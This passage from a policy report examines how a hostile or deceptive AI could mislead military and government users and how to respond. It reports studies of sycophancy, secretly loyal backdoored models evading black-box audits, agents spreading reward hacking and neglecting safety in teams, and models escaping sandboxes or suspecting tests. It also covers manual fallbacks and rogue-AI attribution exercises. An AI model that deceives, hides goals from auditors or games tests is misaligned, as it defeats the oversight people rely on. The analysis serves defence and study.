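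Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" (8.5 per cent against 4.6), although the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary life. But a hostile model that had passed its accuracy tests could truthfully be described the same way.

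Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they want others to repeat it with sergeants and mid-career officers. Intelligence analysts may respond differently again, because they can rarely check an assessment against a visible feature such as an aircraft's wing. The experiment tested only wrong advice, not whether people fail to act because the system gave no alert. A model would cause that second kind of mistake by leaving the missile launchers out of an analyst's queue.

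Real systems are also right far more often than the adviser in this experiment. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People would therefore be less likely to reject a false answer from a model that gives only one in 10,000.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

A model can mislead people without telling them anything false. Princeton researchers Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They had 557 people play a guessing game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The chatbot showed each person the numbers 2-4-6 and asked what rule the numbers followed. In each of three rounds, the person guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right,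 and saw another example.

Batista and Griffiths varied how a chatbot chose examples for people trying to guess a rule about numbers. The rule was "three even numbers". Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" would learn nothing from 8-10-12, which fits that guess, but would learn from 2-8-14 that the guess was too narrow.

| How the chatbot chose examples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
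|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (no instructions) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot rarely found the rule but became more confident. When Batista and Griffiths told the chatbot to praise people enthusiastically, 11.8 per cent of those who used it found the rule. The choice of examples therefore probably did more harm than any compliments.

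Batista and Griffiths also explain mathematically why even a perfectly rational person would fall for this. Suppose she has seen some evidence, d₀, and tells the chatbot her best guess. A neutral source would draw the next piece of evidence, d₁, from the world. A sycophantic one draws it from what she would expect to see if her guess were right. If she updates by Bayes' rule as though d₁ were neutral, then, averaged over all the guesses people might make,

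average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

where h is any possible explanation. As a group, people end up no closer to the truth than they started, although each person becomes surer of her own guess.

Suppose 100 analysts can't tell whether an army is massing for an exercise or an attack, and half guess each way. Each asks a chatbot for relevant reports, and four of the five it finds support her guess. If each supporting report is four times as likely when the guess is right as when it is wrong, and the fifth counts against it equally strongly, the odds she gives her guess rise from even to 64 to 1 (4⁴ ÷ 4). All 100 analysts would then be about 98 per cent sure, although 50 of them would be wrong.

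In the real experiment, participants were paid $1.10 for a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake. The difference between the ordinary chatbot and the random examples was large, but that comparison was not planned in advance. The planned comparison, with the chatbot that contradicted people, only just reached statistical significance. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and newer models may behave better.

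### Why a person's approval may not be an independent check

Armed forces often answer worries about AI by saying that a human approves each step. The value of this depends on how likely the person is to approve a recommendation when it is wrong. For a choice between two answers, that chance is roughly

P(approves | AI is wrong) = e + (1 − e)s

where e is the chance that the person would have got the answer wrong alone, and s is the chance that bad advice talks them out of a right answer.

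Suppose an AI is wrong once in 100 recommendations and its human checker, working alone, is wrong one time in ten. If their errors were independent, one recommendation in 1,000 would be both wrong and approved. But if the checker defers to the AI in 18 per cent of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, roughly the public's rate in the aircraft study, they approve 26 per cent of the wrong recommendations, and 2.6 in 1,000 get through. The checker then catches 74 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 90 per cent if the errors were independent.

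Human review works much less well if the AI also supplies the evidence. In the aircraft experiment, people looked at the picture and committed to an answer before they saw any advice. A Maven user sees the yellow box first, and someone who approves a strike may see only the model's summary. If a hostile model has made the summary consistent with its recommendation, even a careful reader will agree with the recommendation. Then e is close to 1, and human approval stops almost none of the ten wrong recommendations in 1,000.

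Checkers would regain some independence if they recorded a judgment from the original picture before seeing the AI's answer. But this would take time, and a targeting cell that allows 72 seconds per decision would probably soon drop it.

### Auditors looking for a hidden aim

A government can also examine the model before relying on it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit in which some teams trained models with a hidden objective and others tried to discover it. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), tools that interpret a model's internal activity could recover hidden objectives, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

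Lamerton and Roger then gave auditors a more specific problem. They trained three sizes of the openly available Qwen model to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, but in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

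The auditors had black-box access, meaning they could talk to the models but not look inside them. They tried each of five techniques 30 times on every model. They found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew what sort of conversation would trigger it but not who benefited. Once they knew the name of the politician who benefited, their success rate on the three main models ranged from zero to 17 per cent, depending on the technique. An automated auditor called Petri, which holds its own test conversations, could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones either.

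When Lamerton and Roger gave Petri both the name and the trigger, the loyal models showed the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations. But the smallest Qwen model gave similar answers in 70 per cent before any loyalty training. Even with this information, an auditor who relied on that test alone would have wrongly judged that model to be loyal.

Auditors could instead work through a list of names and situations and look for the name that stands out. With 1,000 names, 100 situations and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 2 million conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider it prohibitively expensive. It surely is for researchers, but a government with more than $1.5 billion to spend on Maven could perhaps afford it. However, nobody can list every situation that might matter, and somebody has to decide which names to include. An agency that would never think to test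 whether the AI is loyal to its own president's officials would leave their names off the list.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying 100 randomly chosen training conversations were, and repeated this for several mixtures of normal and tainted data. In three of the mixtures, the samples should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 tainted conversations, and the model gave its top score to 5, 3 and 1 of them. It missed more than half overall, but finding one is enough to start an investigation.

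This would be harder at full scale. In each of the three batches, the monitor also gave its top score to two harmless conversations. At that rate, it would raise 5 million false alarms in a collection of 250 million documents. If the collection contained 250 malicious documents, the number that sufficed in the Anthropic experiment Banerjee and Aarne cite, at most one alarm in 20,000 would be real. And a government can inspect training data only if the developer has kept it and will share it.

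The Qwen models are small and old by current standards, and their loyalty was unreliable outside conversations like those in training. A loyalty that rarely affects a model's behaviour is harder to find but also does less damage. Any one technique could also have a true success rate of nearly 10 per cent and still find nothing in 30 attempts. Lamerton and Roger did not test tools that examine a model's internals, but they expect such tools to do better, as these did in the 2025 audit. A government that buys a model without the right to examine its internals cannot use the method with the best record so far. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

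### AI agents checking other agents

If agencies use AI to monitor AI, AI agents will read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), from Harvard Business School, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on what happens when agents can see each other's cheating. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests for each program was faulty, so a correct program always failed it. Under the rules, agents had to submit honest work or stop and report the problem. Writing code specifically to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

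Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The table combines several of them.

| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it worked alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

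The AI reviewer approved only one cheat in 172. But the rejected work stayed in the shared record, and about a third of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. When a teammate's cheat had no label, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning in the team chat, but 82 per cent did so when the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

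Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, where 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Cheating spread less to new tasks. Within one conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were about twice as likely to cheat on the next problem (70 per cent against 32 per cent), but most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

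Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see an accepted cheat. That may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The agents may also have copied the cheat only because it showed them how to pass. Agents can copy cheats without any hostile plan, but a hostile agent could exploit this by getting one bad piece of work accepted.

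Sometimes no agent checks for a problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

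Teams of agents usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's gap was 3 points, the smallest of the five models tested. Good results from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, therefore did not reliably predict how a team would behave.

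Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix the problem when they did. Adjusting for these three behaviours removed 84 per cent of the difference between teams and single agents. The explanation worked less well for the news task. The team agents' behaviour resembles the attitude of the Pentagon office that passed on Curveball's reports and regarded itself as only a conduit.

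Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and appoint a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any other agent's work. Chat warnings did help in Vaid's experiments, but there an honest agent had already noticed the problem, whereas in these teams often no agent had.

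All the agents in this study were Claude models that were meant to cooperate, and Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the research. A safety lead protects against neglect, but a hostile one would have permission to alter everything the other agents produced. It would therefore make sense to give that job to a person or a separately trained model, though Srinivasan and colleagues did not test either arrangement.

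### How often current models break rules in tests

Developers also measure how often models break rules when no other agent sets an example. One common test puts the model in a sandbox, an environment meant to stop a program from reaching anything outside it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's newest model was less likely to try to escape in controlled tests. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives the company's figures for a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying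 model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards, and is available to the public.

This is a large improvement in about five months. But in June Anthropic (2026) had rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5, the model with the 39 per cent figure, as "very low", and in July that model attacked a real software project during a British government test. Officials who read a developer's risk rating should therefore ask for the misconduct rates behind it.

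Routine monitoring finds misconduct much less often than tests designed to tempt a model. For Mythos 5.1, which came between the two, Anthropic reported certain kinds of misconduct in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. An agency whose agents produce a million responses a day could still see almost 100 cases daily. Anthropic said these cases were attempts to finish the user's task and that it found no long-term strategic deception, though monitoring would miss any deception that fooled the monitor.

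Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complied with an operator's standing instructions to assert something it would otherwise identify as false. In an intelligence agency, whoever wrote those instructions might be able to mislead every analyst who used the model without tampering with the model.

Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a deliberately pessimistic case, if a model suspected a test in nine scenarios out of ten and behaved perfectly in all of those, an overall rule-breaking rate of 3.1 per cent would mean that it broke the rules in 31 per cent of the scenarios it took to be real. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but the 3.1 per cent figure alone cannot rule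 it out.

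## Exercises in fighting and governing without digital systems

If officials cannot rule out that a model is hostile, they may have to switch it off and work without it. Armed forces use the term "degraded mode" for working with manual or simpler methods when some or all digital systems are lost. They practise this because enemies jam radios and break into networks, so their exercises provide more evidence about missing signals than about a hostile AI.

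Most of the methods are older than the computer.

| Method | How it works | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Map and compass | Soldiers take bearings on landmarks and count their paces | Slow, and difficult at night or in featureless country |
| Celestial navigation | A navigator measures the height of the sun or stars above the horizon | Needs a clear sky and an accurate clock |
| Courier | A person carries the message | Takes as long as the journey, and the enemy may catch the courier |
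| Field telephone | A wire connects two handsets | Someone has to lay the wire, and shells and vehicles cut it |
| High-frequency radio | Signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and can cross an ocean without a satellite | Carries little data, and an enemy can jam it or locate the sender |
| Paper log | Clerks write down every report and order | Slow to search, and usually in one place |

A headquarters that relies on these methods cannot direct every move, so commanders give orders that state the aim and leave the method to the unit. A company told only to guard a certain bridge has nothing to do if the bridge is destroyed, but one told to stop missile launchers from crossing the river before dark can look for the next bridge without asking anyone. Such orders do not help if a hostile AI has already misled the commander who set the aim.

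### The war game that Red won too early

In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million war game that combined live troops with computer simulations. The American side, Blue, had the best sensors and networks available and some that did not exist yet. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, Red.

Van Riper knew that Blue could intercept almost anything electronic, and his declassified report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), describes a command system designed with that in mind. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, control towers signalled pilots with lights instead of radio, and officers who had known each other for years worked from orders that stated the aim. Blue assumed that once bombing had destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to mobile and satellite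 phones, which Blue could intercept.

Red struck first, with missiles and aircraft, and defeated the simulated American battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024). Red had rehearsed the attack the day before with about two-thirds of the aircraft, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue.

The dispute is about what happened next. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships, because Blue needed the others to continue the exercise. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Red's forces. Controllers had Red's air defences turn on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and later scripted a surrender on two islands. When Blue could not find Red's commander, they scripted his location so that Blue could kill him. Van Riper concluded that Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy and that the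 results could not validate Blue's methods.

The controllers had practical reasons, since live troops were waiting to carry out landings on a fixed schedule and a game that ended on its first day would have taught little. The simulation also helped Red in some ways. Its rules kept Blue's ships close to shore among civilian traffic, and a software limitation prevented some of Blue's defences from shooting down air-launched missiles. But when a retired naval officer rescored the attack without any hits from those missiles, only one more ship, a cruiser, survived.

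Van Riper's view of the later stages is the more convincing one, since nobody can learn much from a battle with a scripted ending. The opening attack suggests that a force can coordinate a large operation with hardly any radio traffic if it plans beforehand and chooses when to strike. The attack is little evidence of how fast couriers are, because the exercise only simulated them. Red also had modern missiles, so only its communications were old-fashioned.

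### Jammed brigades

At the National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, visiting American brigades fight a resident opposing force that actually jams their radios. US Army doctrine calls for four layers of communication: primary, alternative, contingency and emergency. Officers quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026) say they never shut down a brigade's communications completely, because it can always switch to another layer. But crackling radio calls or short text messages then replace the digital map. Decisions take longer, and units attack one at a time, which makes them easy to destroy.

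The resident force copes better because it sends information over all four layers all the time, so losing one hardly matters, and because its junior leaders decide for themselves when to switch. It also fights eight to ten simulated battles a year, far more than an ordinary brigade could. Its commander, Colonel Kevin Black, says it has successfully tested AI-generated orders and cloned voices on visiting units. A brigade that falls back on voice radio may therefore be moving to a channel that is easier to forge.

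Jamming has also affected NATO exercises. During Trident Juncture in Norway in autumn 2018, Norway accused Russia of jamming GPS in the far north, where airline pilots had to rely on other instruments. Public accounts of all these exercises describe delay and confusion but give no figures for the time or accuracy lost.

### Ukraine: jamming and Starlink

GPS signals come from satellites about 20,000 kilometres away and are so faint that a nearby transmitter can drown them out. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2023 that the American Excalibur shell, which steers by GPS, was about 70 per cent effective when Ukraine first used it but 6 per cent effective six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. *Suppressed GPS in Ukraine fuels development of US Army navigation tech* (Demarest, 2023) reports that the US Army has since used the conditions in Ukraine to measure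 how well its own navigation equipment performs.

Ukraine's drone crews depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. In July 2025 a software failure inside the company, not an attack, took Starlink down for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, wrote that it was down "across the entire front" (Forces News' *Starlink outage cuts off Ukrainian frontline drone units during overnight global disruption*). Crews flew combat missions without a video feed, according to The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*.

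Russia had a longer outage. Its troops had been using smuggled Starlink terminals, and in early February 2026 SpaceX blocked every terminal in the area that was not registered in Ukraine. At least nine bloggers close to the Russian army confirmed the outage, according to The Moscow Times' *Pro-War Bloggers Report Starlink Outage on Ukrainian Front Line* (2026). Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, claimed that Russian command had "collapsed" and that assaults had stopped in many areas. Officers from several Ukrainian units at least partly agreed (Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown*).

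"Collapsed" was probably too strong a word. The Warsaw think tank OSW (2026) reported that Russian forces relied mainly on traditional communications for several days and were delivering replacement terminals to the front in bulk by 9 February. Ukraine used the interval to counterattack and improve its positions, according to an expert quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink* (2026). But the gains were local. By mid-February Russian shelling had increased again, mostly against positions the Russians had mapped long before (Axel Springer Global Reporters Network's *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline*). The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block had weakened Russia's strikes on distant supply routes but was unlikely to stop those closer to the front.

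### Restoring the power by hand

On 23 December 2015 hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies within half an hour of each other and cut off about 225,000 customers. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the hackers had probably been inside the networks for six months or more. They used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at the substations, then wiped computers and ruined the devices that carried commands to the breakers, so that operators could not close them remotely. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of fake calls, which kept customers from reporting outages.

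The substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. Crews drove out, found the open breakers and closed them by hand, and the power was back within six hours, according to E&E News. The recovery was impressive, but the blackout was fairly small, and two months later the companies were still running their networks under constraints.

Civil administrations can also work by hand, though with more difficulty. In May 2021 Ireland's health service switched off all its computer systems to contain a ransomware attack. The attackers had been in its systems for eight weeks before anyone acted. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments, and restoring nearly all the servers took until September.

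### Why fallbacks decay

American engineers noticed that their own utilities might not manage manual control as the Ukrainians had, because the utilities had automated the work and cut the staff. One engineer told E&E News about a man called Fred, who "used to sleep at the substation with his dog" and changed settings when someone phoned him. An official at the Department of Homeland Security said that manual control is much easier in one small region than across several states.

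Skills disappear too, as the US Navy found with celestial navigation. A navigator with a sextant, an instrument for measuring angles, can fix a ship's position to within a mile or two. The calculation depends on the exact time, and a clock that is four seconds wrong can shift the result by a nautical mile. GPS is accurate to a few metres and takes no skill. The Naval Academy dropped its full course in 1998 and, according to the U.S. Navy, had removed the subject completely by 2006. The Navy resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011. An instructor told Military Times (2015), "There's about 10 years when the Navy didn't teach to celestial."

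The academy began teaching celestial navigation again in 2015, mainly out of fear of cyberattacks. The new lessons took three hours. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, objected that they surveyed the subject without teaching a navigator's core work. That seems fair, because an officer who has taken them has the useful knowledge that the method exists but probably could not use it to bring a ship home.

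A ten-year gap in training does lasting damage even if the training resumes. If 15 per cent of a navy's officers leave each year, only about 20 per cent of those serving at the end of the gap will have learned the skill (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). The next instructors have to come from that group, and few of them will have practised the skill recently.

AI may erode skills faster than staff turnover does. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI aid for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the aid, doctors found growths in 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) describes a yearlong American study that is now testing whether people notice and remember less when they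 have navigation aids. The US Army has already put new emphasis on maps and compasses, according to *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, 2026).

Cuts in staff are harder to measure. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a case study for Georgetown University, gives the background to Whitworth's claim that 20 people with Maven had matched the cell of 2,000 from the invasion of Iraq. The 20 belonged to the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and did this in exercises. Probasco interviewed members of the corps and the contractors who built the system, but her study is about how they built it and does not explain how they measured performance.

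The figure of 2,000 is also doubtful. It probably comes from the total staff of the invasion's air operations centre, which was 1,966 according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), though neither document links the two figures. Those staff planned 41,404 flights, including refuelling and transport. Only some of them worked on fleeting targets, which had a separate team (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File*). The true saving in staff is therefore likely to be well below a hundred to one.

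The difference in staffing could still be large enough to rule out a return to manual work. In 30 days the centre directed 842 missions against fleeting or mobile targets, about 28 a day. If that took all 1,966 people, 20 people working without Maven at the same rate per person would manage two missions a week. If it took only 200, the 20 would manage about three a day. In either case, a corps that lost Maven would need staff it no longer has to match the centre's 28 missions a day.

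Paper records are the easiest part of a manual fallback to overlook. London's ambulance staff could return to printed slips in 1992 because they had only recently stopped using them. Staff in an office that has kept its maps, contact lists and unit strengths on a server for ten years can still write things down, but they have no paper records to start from.

### Winning, or only surviving

Armies defeated capable enemies for centuries without computers, but those enemies were just as slow. A force in degraded mode has to fight one that may still be fast, and how much this matters depends on the target. If a target stays in one place for m hours on average and might leave at any moment, the chance that it is still there t hours after someone sees it is

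P(still there) = e^(−t/m)

Suppose a missile launcher stays in one place for two hours on average. If a digital chain takes 15 minutes from sighting to strike, the launcher will still be there 88 per cent of the time. If couriers and field telephones take three hours, that falls to 22 per cent. The slower chain can still hit a fixed target such as a bridge. Russian gunners were in roughly this position in February 2026, when they could still shell the trenches on their maps but had more trouble with new targets.

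A hostile AI would offer both fixed and moving targets. Data centres and power lines do not move, so a government could send soldiers to them with written orders. Copies of a model on unidentified servers could move within minutes, and a courier would not know where to go. But an AI needs electricity and networks more than an infantry company does, so a government that shut down its own networks might handicap the AI more than itself, at least while hospitals and food suppliers could cope. Players in crisis games have discussed this option.

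On this evidence, a prepared force could probably hold its ground, protect known sites and destroy fixed targets for days or weeks. The main evidence that it could do more is Red's attack in 2002, but Red had months to prepare and chose when to start. A state that discovered a hostile AI in its command system would have neither advantage.

### Knowing when to switch

Non-digital fallbacks help only if someone decides to switch to them. In May 2026 the US Army jammed its own 4th Infantry Division during Ivy Mass, an exercise to test its new command network. The opposing force got its best results by jamming the division only partly. Soldiers blamed the poor connection on a fault and spent their time troubleshooting instead of using the counter-jamming equipment they had with them (Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* (2026)). The opposing commander, Lieutenant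 Colonel John Brasher, thought this worked better than a complete shutdown, because a brigade that knows it has lost its network finds a way around it.

Those soldiers could at least see that something was wrong, but a model that falsified one report in 10,000 would not slow screens or drop calls. The Army is developing algorithms for the new network that should tell users whether they are facing a fault or an attack. Such a warning would help against a jammer, but a hostile AI inside the network might be able to suppress it.

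Switching back raises the same difficulty. After the Ukrainian blackout, the security specialist Michael Assante asked how a utility could tell whether more malware remained hidden in its equipment. Irish hospitals could use their computers again once technicians had cleaned the machines, but nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a suspect AI model is clean.

The resident force in the Mojave has a partial solution. It uses its backups every day, so it does not have to detect an attack before switching to them. A headquarters could do something similar by having a few people work from original reports, on paper, one day a month, and compare their conclusions with the model's. This would maintain their skills and might expose a discrepancy. The headquarters should pick the day at random and keep it off the shared calendar, since a hostile model could read it there and give accurate answers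 that day.

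## Telling a hostile AI from a state, a criminal or a fault

When the US Army jammed one of its own divisions in May 2026, soldiers mistook the attack for a fault. If a government's networks go wrong, the possible causes include a fault, a foreign state, a criminal gang and a hostile AI. Identifying the cause is called attribution, and a mistake can be dangerous because the right response to one cause may be the worst response to another.

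### How investigators name a culprit

Investigators of cyberattacks rely on four kinds of evidence.

Attackers leave technical traces on the victim's machines, such as reused code, favourite tools and signs of the hours they work. In October 2026 the FBI tied a theft of emails in Southeast Asia to hackers linked to the Chinese company Integrity Technology Group, and said they had used custom tools and a scanner with more than 1,300 scripts, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (2026).

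Infrastructure means the servers, accounts and payments behind an attack. After break-ins at the Justice Department, NASA and the Senate, American prosecutors said a firm in China ran two of the hacking platforms involved, and that the firm's clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and military (CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026)).

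Motive is weaker evidence, because several parties often gain from the same attack. Secret intelligence can be the most convincing evidence, but governments can rarely publish it. In 2014 Dutch intelligence officers got into the network of a Russian hacking group. According to the newspaper de Volkskrant, they also took over a security camera outside the group's office and photographed the hackers coming to work.

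| Evidence | What an autonomous AI would lack | What it could imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical traces | Office hours, holidays and a mother tongue | A known group's code, tools and timetable |
| Infrastructure | A legal identity and a bank account of its own | A customer who rents servers with stolen cards |
| Motive | Any need for a salary or a promotion | A criminal, by demanding a ransom |
| Secret intelligence | Superiors, colleagues and an office | Orders from a government, on channels it controls |

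People already forge the first kind of evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that resembled North Korean malware. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky found that somebody had faked the resemblance, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. An AI that has read published reports on hacking groups would know which traces investigators look for.

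An attack's sophistication used to be a clue to its source as well, because few organisations other than states could assemble enough experts for a complex attack. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that AI will ease this shortage of experts. If he is right, sophistication will become a weaker clue.

Detecting that an AI is doing the hacking is easier than working out who, if anyone, is behind it. In 2024 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, set up decoy servers with hidden instructions that a language model might follow and a person would ignore. It also timed the replies to help tell the two apart. Neither method can show whether anyone gave the AI its orders. An attack may also fit more than one category, since a state could launch an agent and then lose control of it.

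### Why good evidence may not be enough

Suppose a government finds an intruder that has worked without a pause for days, taken over spare computing power, demanded no money and stolen no secrets. All the numbers here are invented. The second column gives the probability of each cause before this discovery, and the third gives the chance of seeing such behaviour if that cause is the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total of the products:

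P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) / total

| Cause | Probability before | Chance of this evidence | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 45% | 0.1 | 0.0450 | 46% |
| Criminal | 35% | 0.1 | 0.0350 | 36% |
| Fault | 19% | 0.05 | 0.0095 | 10% |
| Hostile AI | 1% | 0.8 | 0.0080 | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0975 | 100% |

A hostile AI is eight times as likely as a state to produce the evidence, but the probability that one is responsible rises only to about 8 per cent because it started so low. An official who concluded that a state was the most likely culprit would be reasoning correctly but might still be wrong.

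A second, independent discovery of the same strength would raise the figure to 43 per cent and make a hostile AI the leading suspect. But two findings from the same logs may not be independent. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows. If it were 5 per cent, the first discovery alone would raise it to 32 per cent. If officials started at zero, as people tend to with a threat they have never seen, no evidence could raise it.

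AI-run attacks by ordinary hackers also weaken this kind of evidence. If most states and gangs use AI agents, an intruder that never sleeps, which once looked strange, could be working for any of them. The remaining differences are in the intruder's goals, which a patient one may not reveal for a long time.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tested how officials might handle this uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs of its Robot Insurgency exercise, held over two months from the spring of 2025. Fifty people played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were other current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts. Each run had two turns, lasted two hours and required no preparation.

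In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through networks worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

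The players' preferred response depended on who was responsible for the attack, and the responses were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to deter or pre-empt a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further, which a government could hardly do while mobilising against China.

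They also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications
- isolating data centres that might be compromised
- preparing ways to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles

Measures like these suit a government that puts the chance of a hostile AI at only 8 per cent. Isolating a data centre would be worthwhile if it cost less than 8 per cent of the damage it would prevent if the AI were hostile, and it might also stop a human attacker. But it would still disrupt every hospital or bank that used the data centre, so the term "no-regret" is slightly optimistic.

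The players mostly discovered what they lacked. They had no plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. They wanted experts who could quickly analyse a captured model, but most of those experts work for AI companies. In every run they wanted to counterattack in the second turn but did not know how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two runs where they discussed the public's role, they could not agree on whether civilians should smash suspect machines.

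Players in only one of the four runs pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone networks they would need to coordinate all this. Smith and colleagues do not say why the others missed it, but it may be because the players were sitting around a table with a facilitator and did not need telephones during the exercise.

### Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND's European branch, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, developed similar exercises for Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn,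 another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

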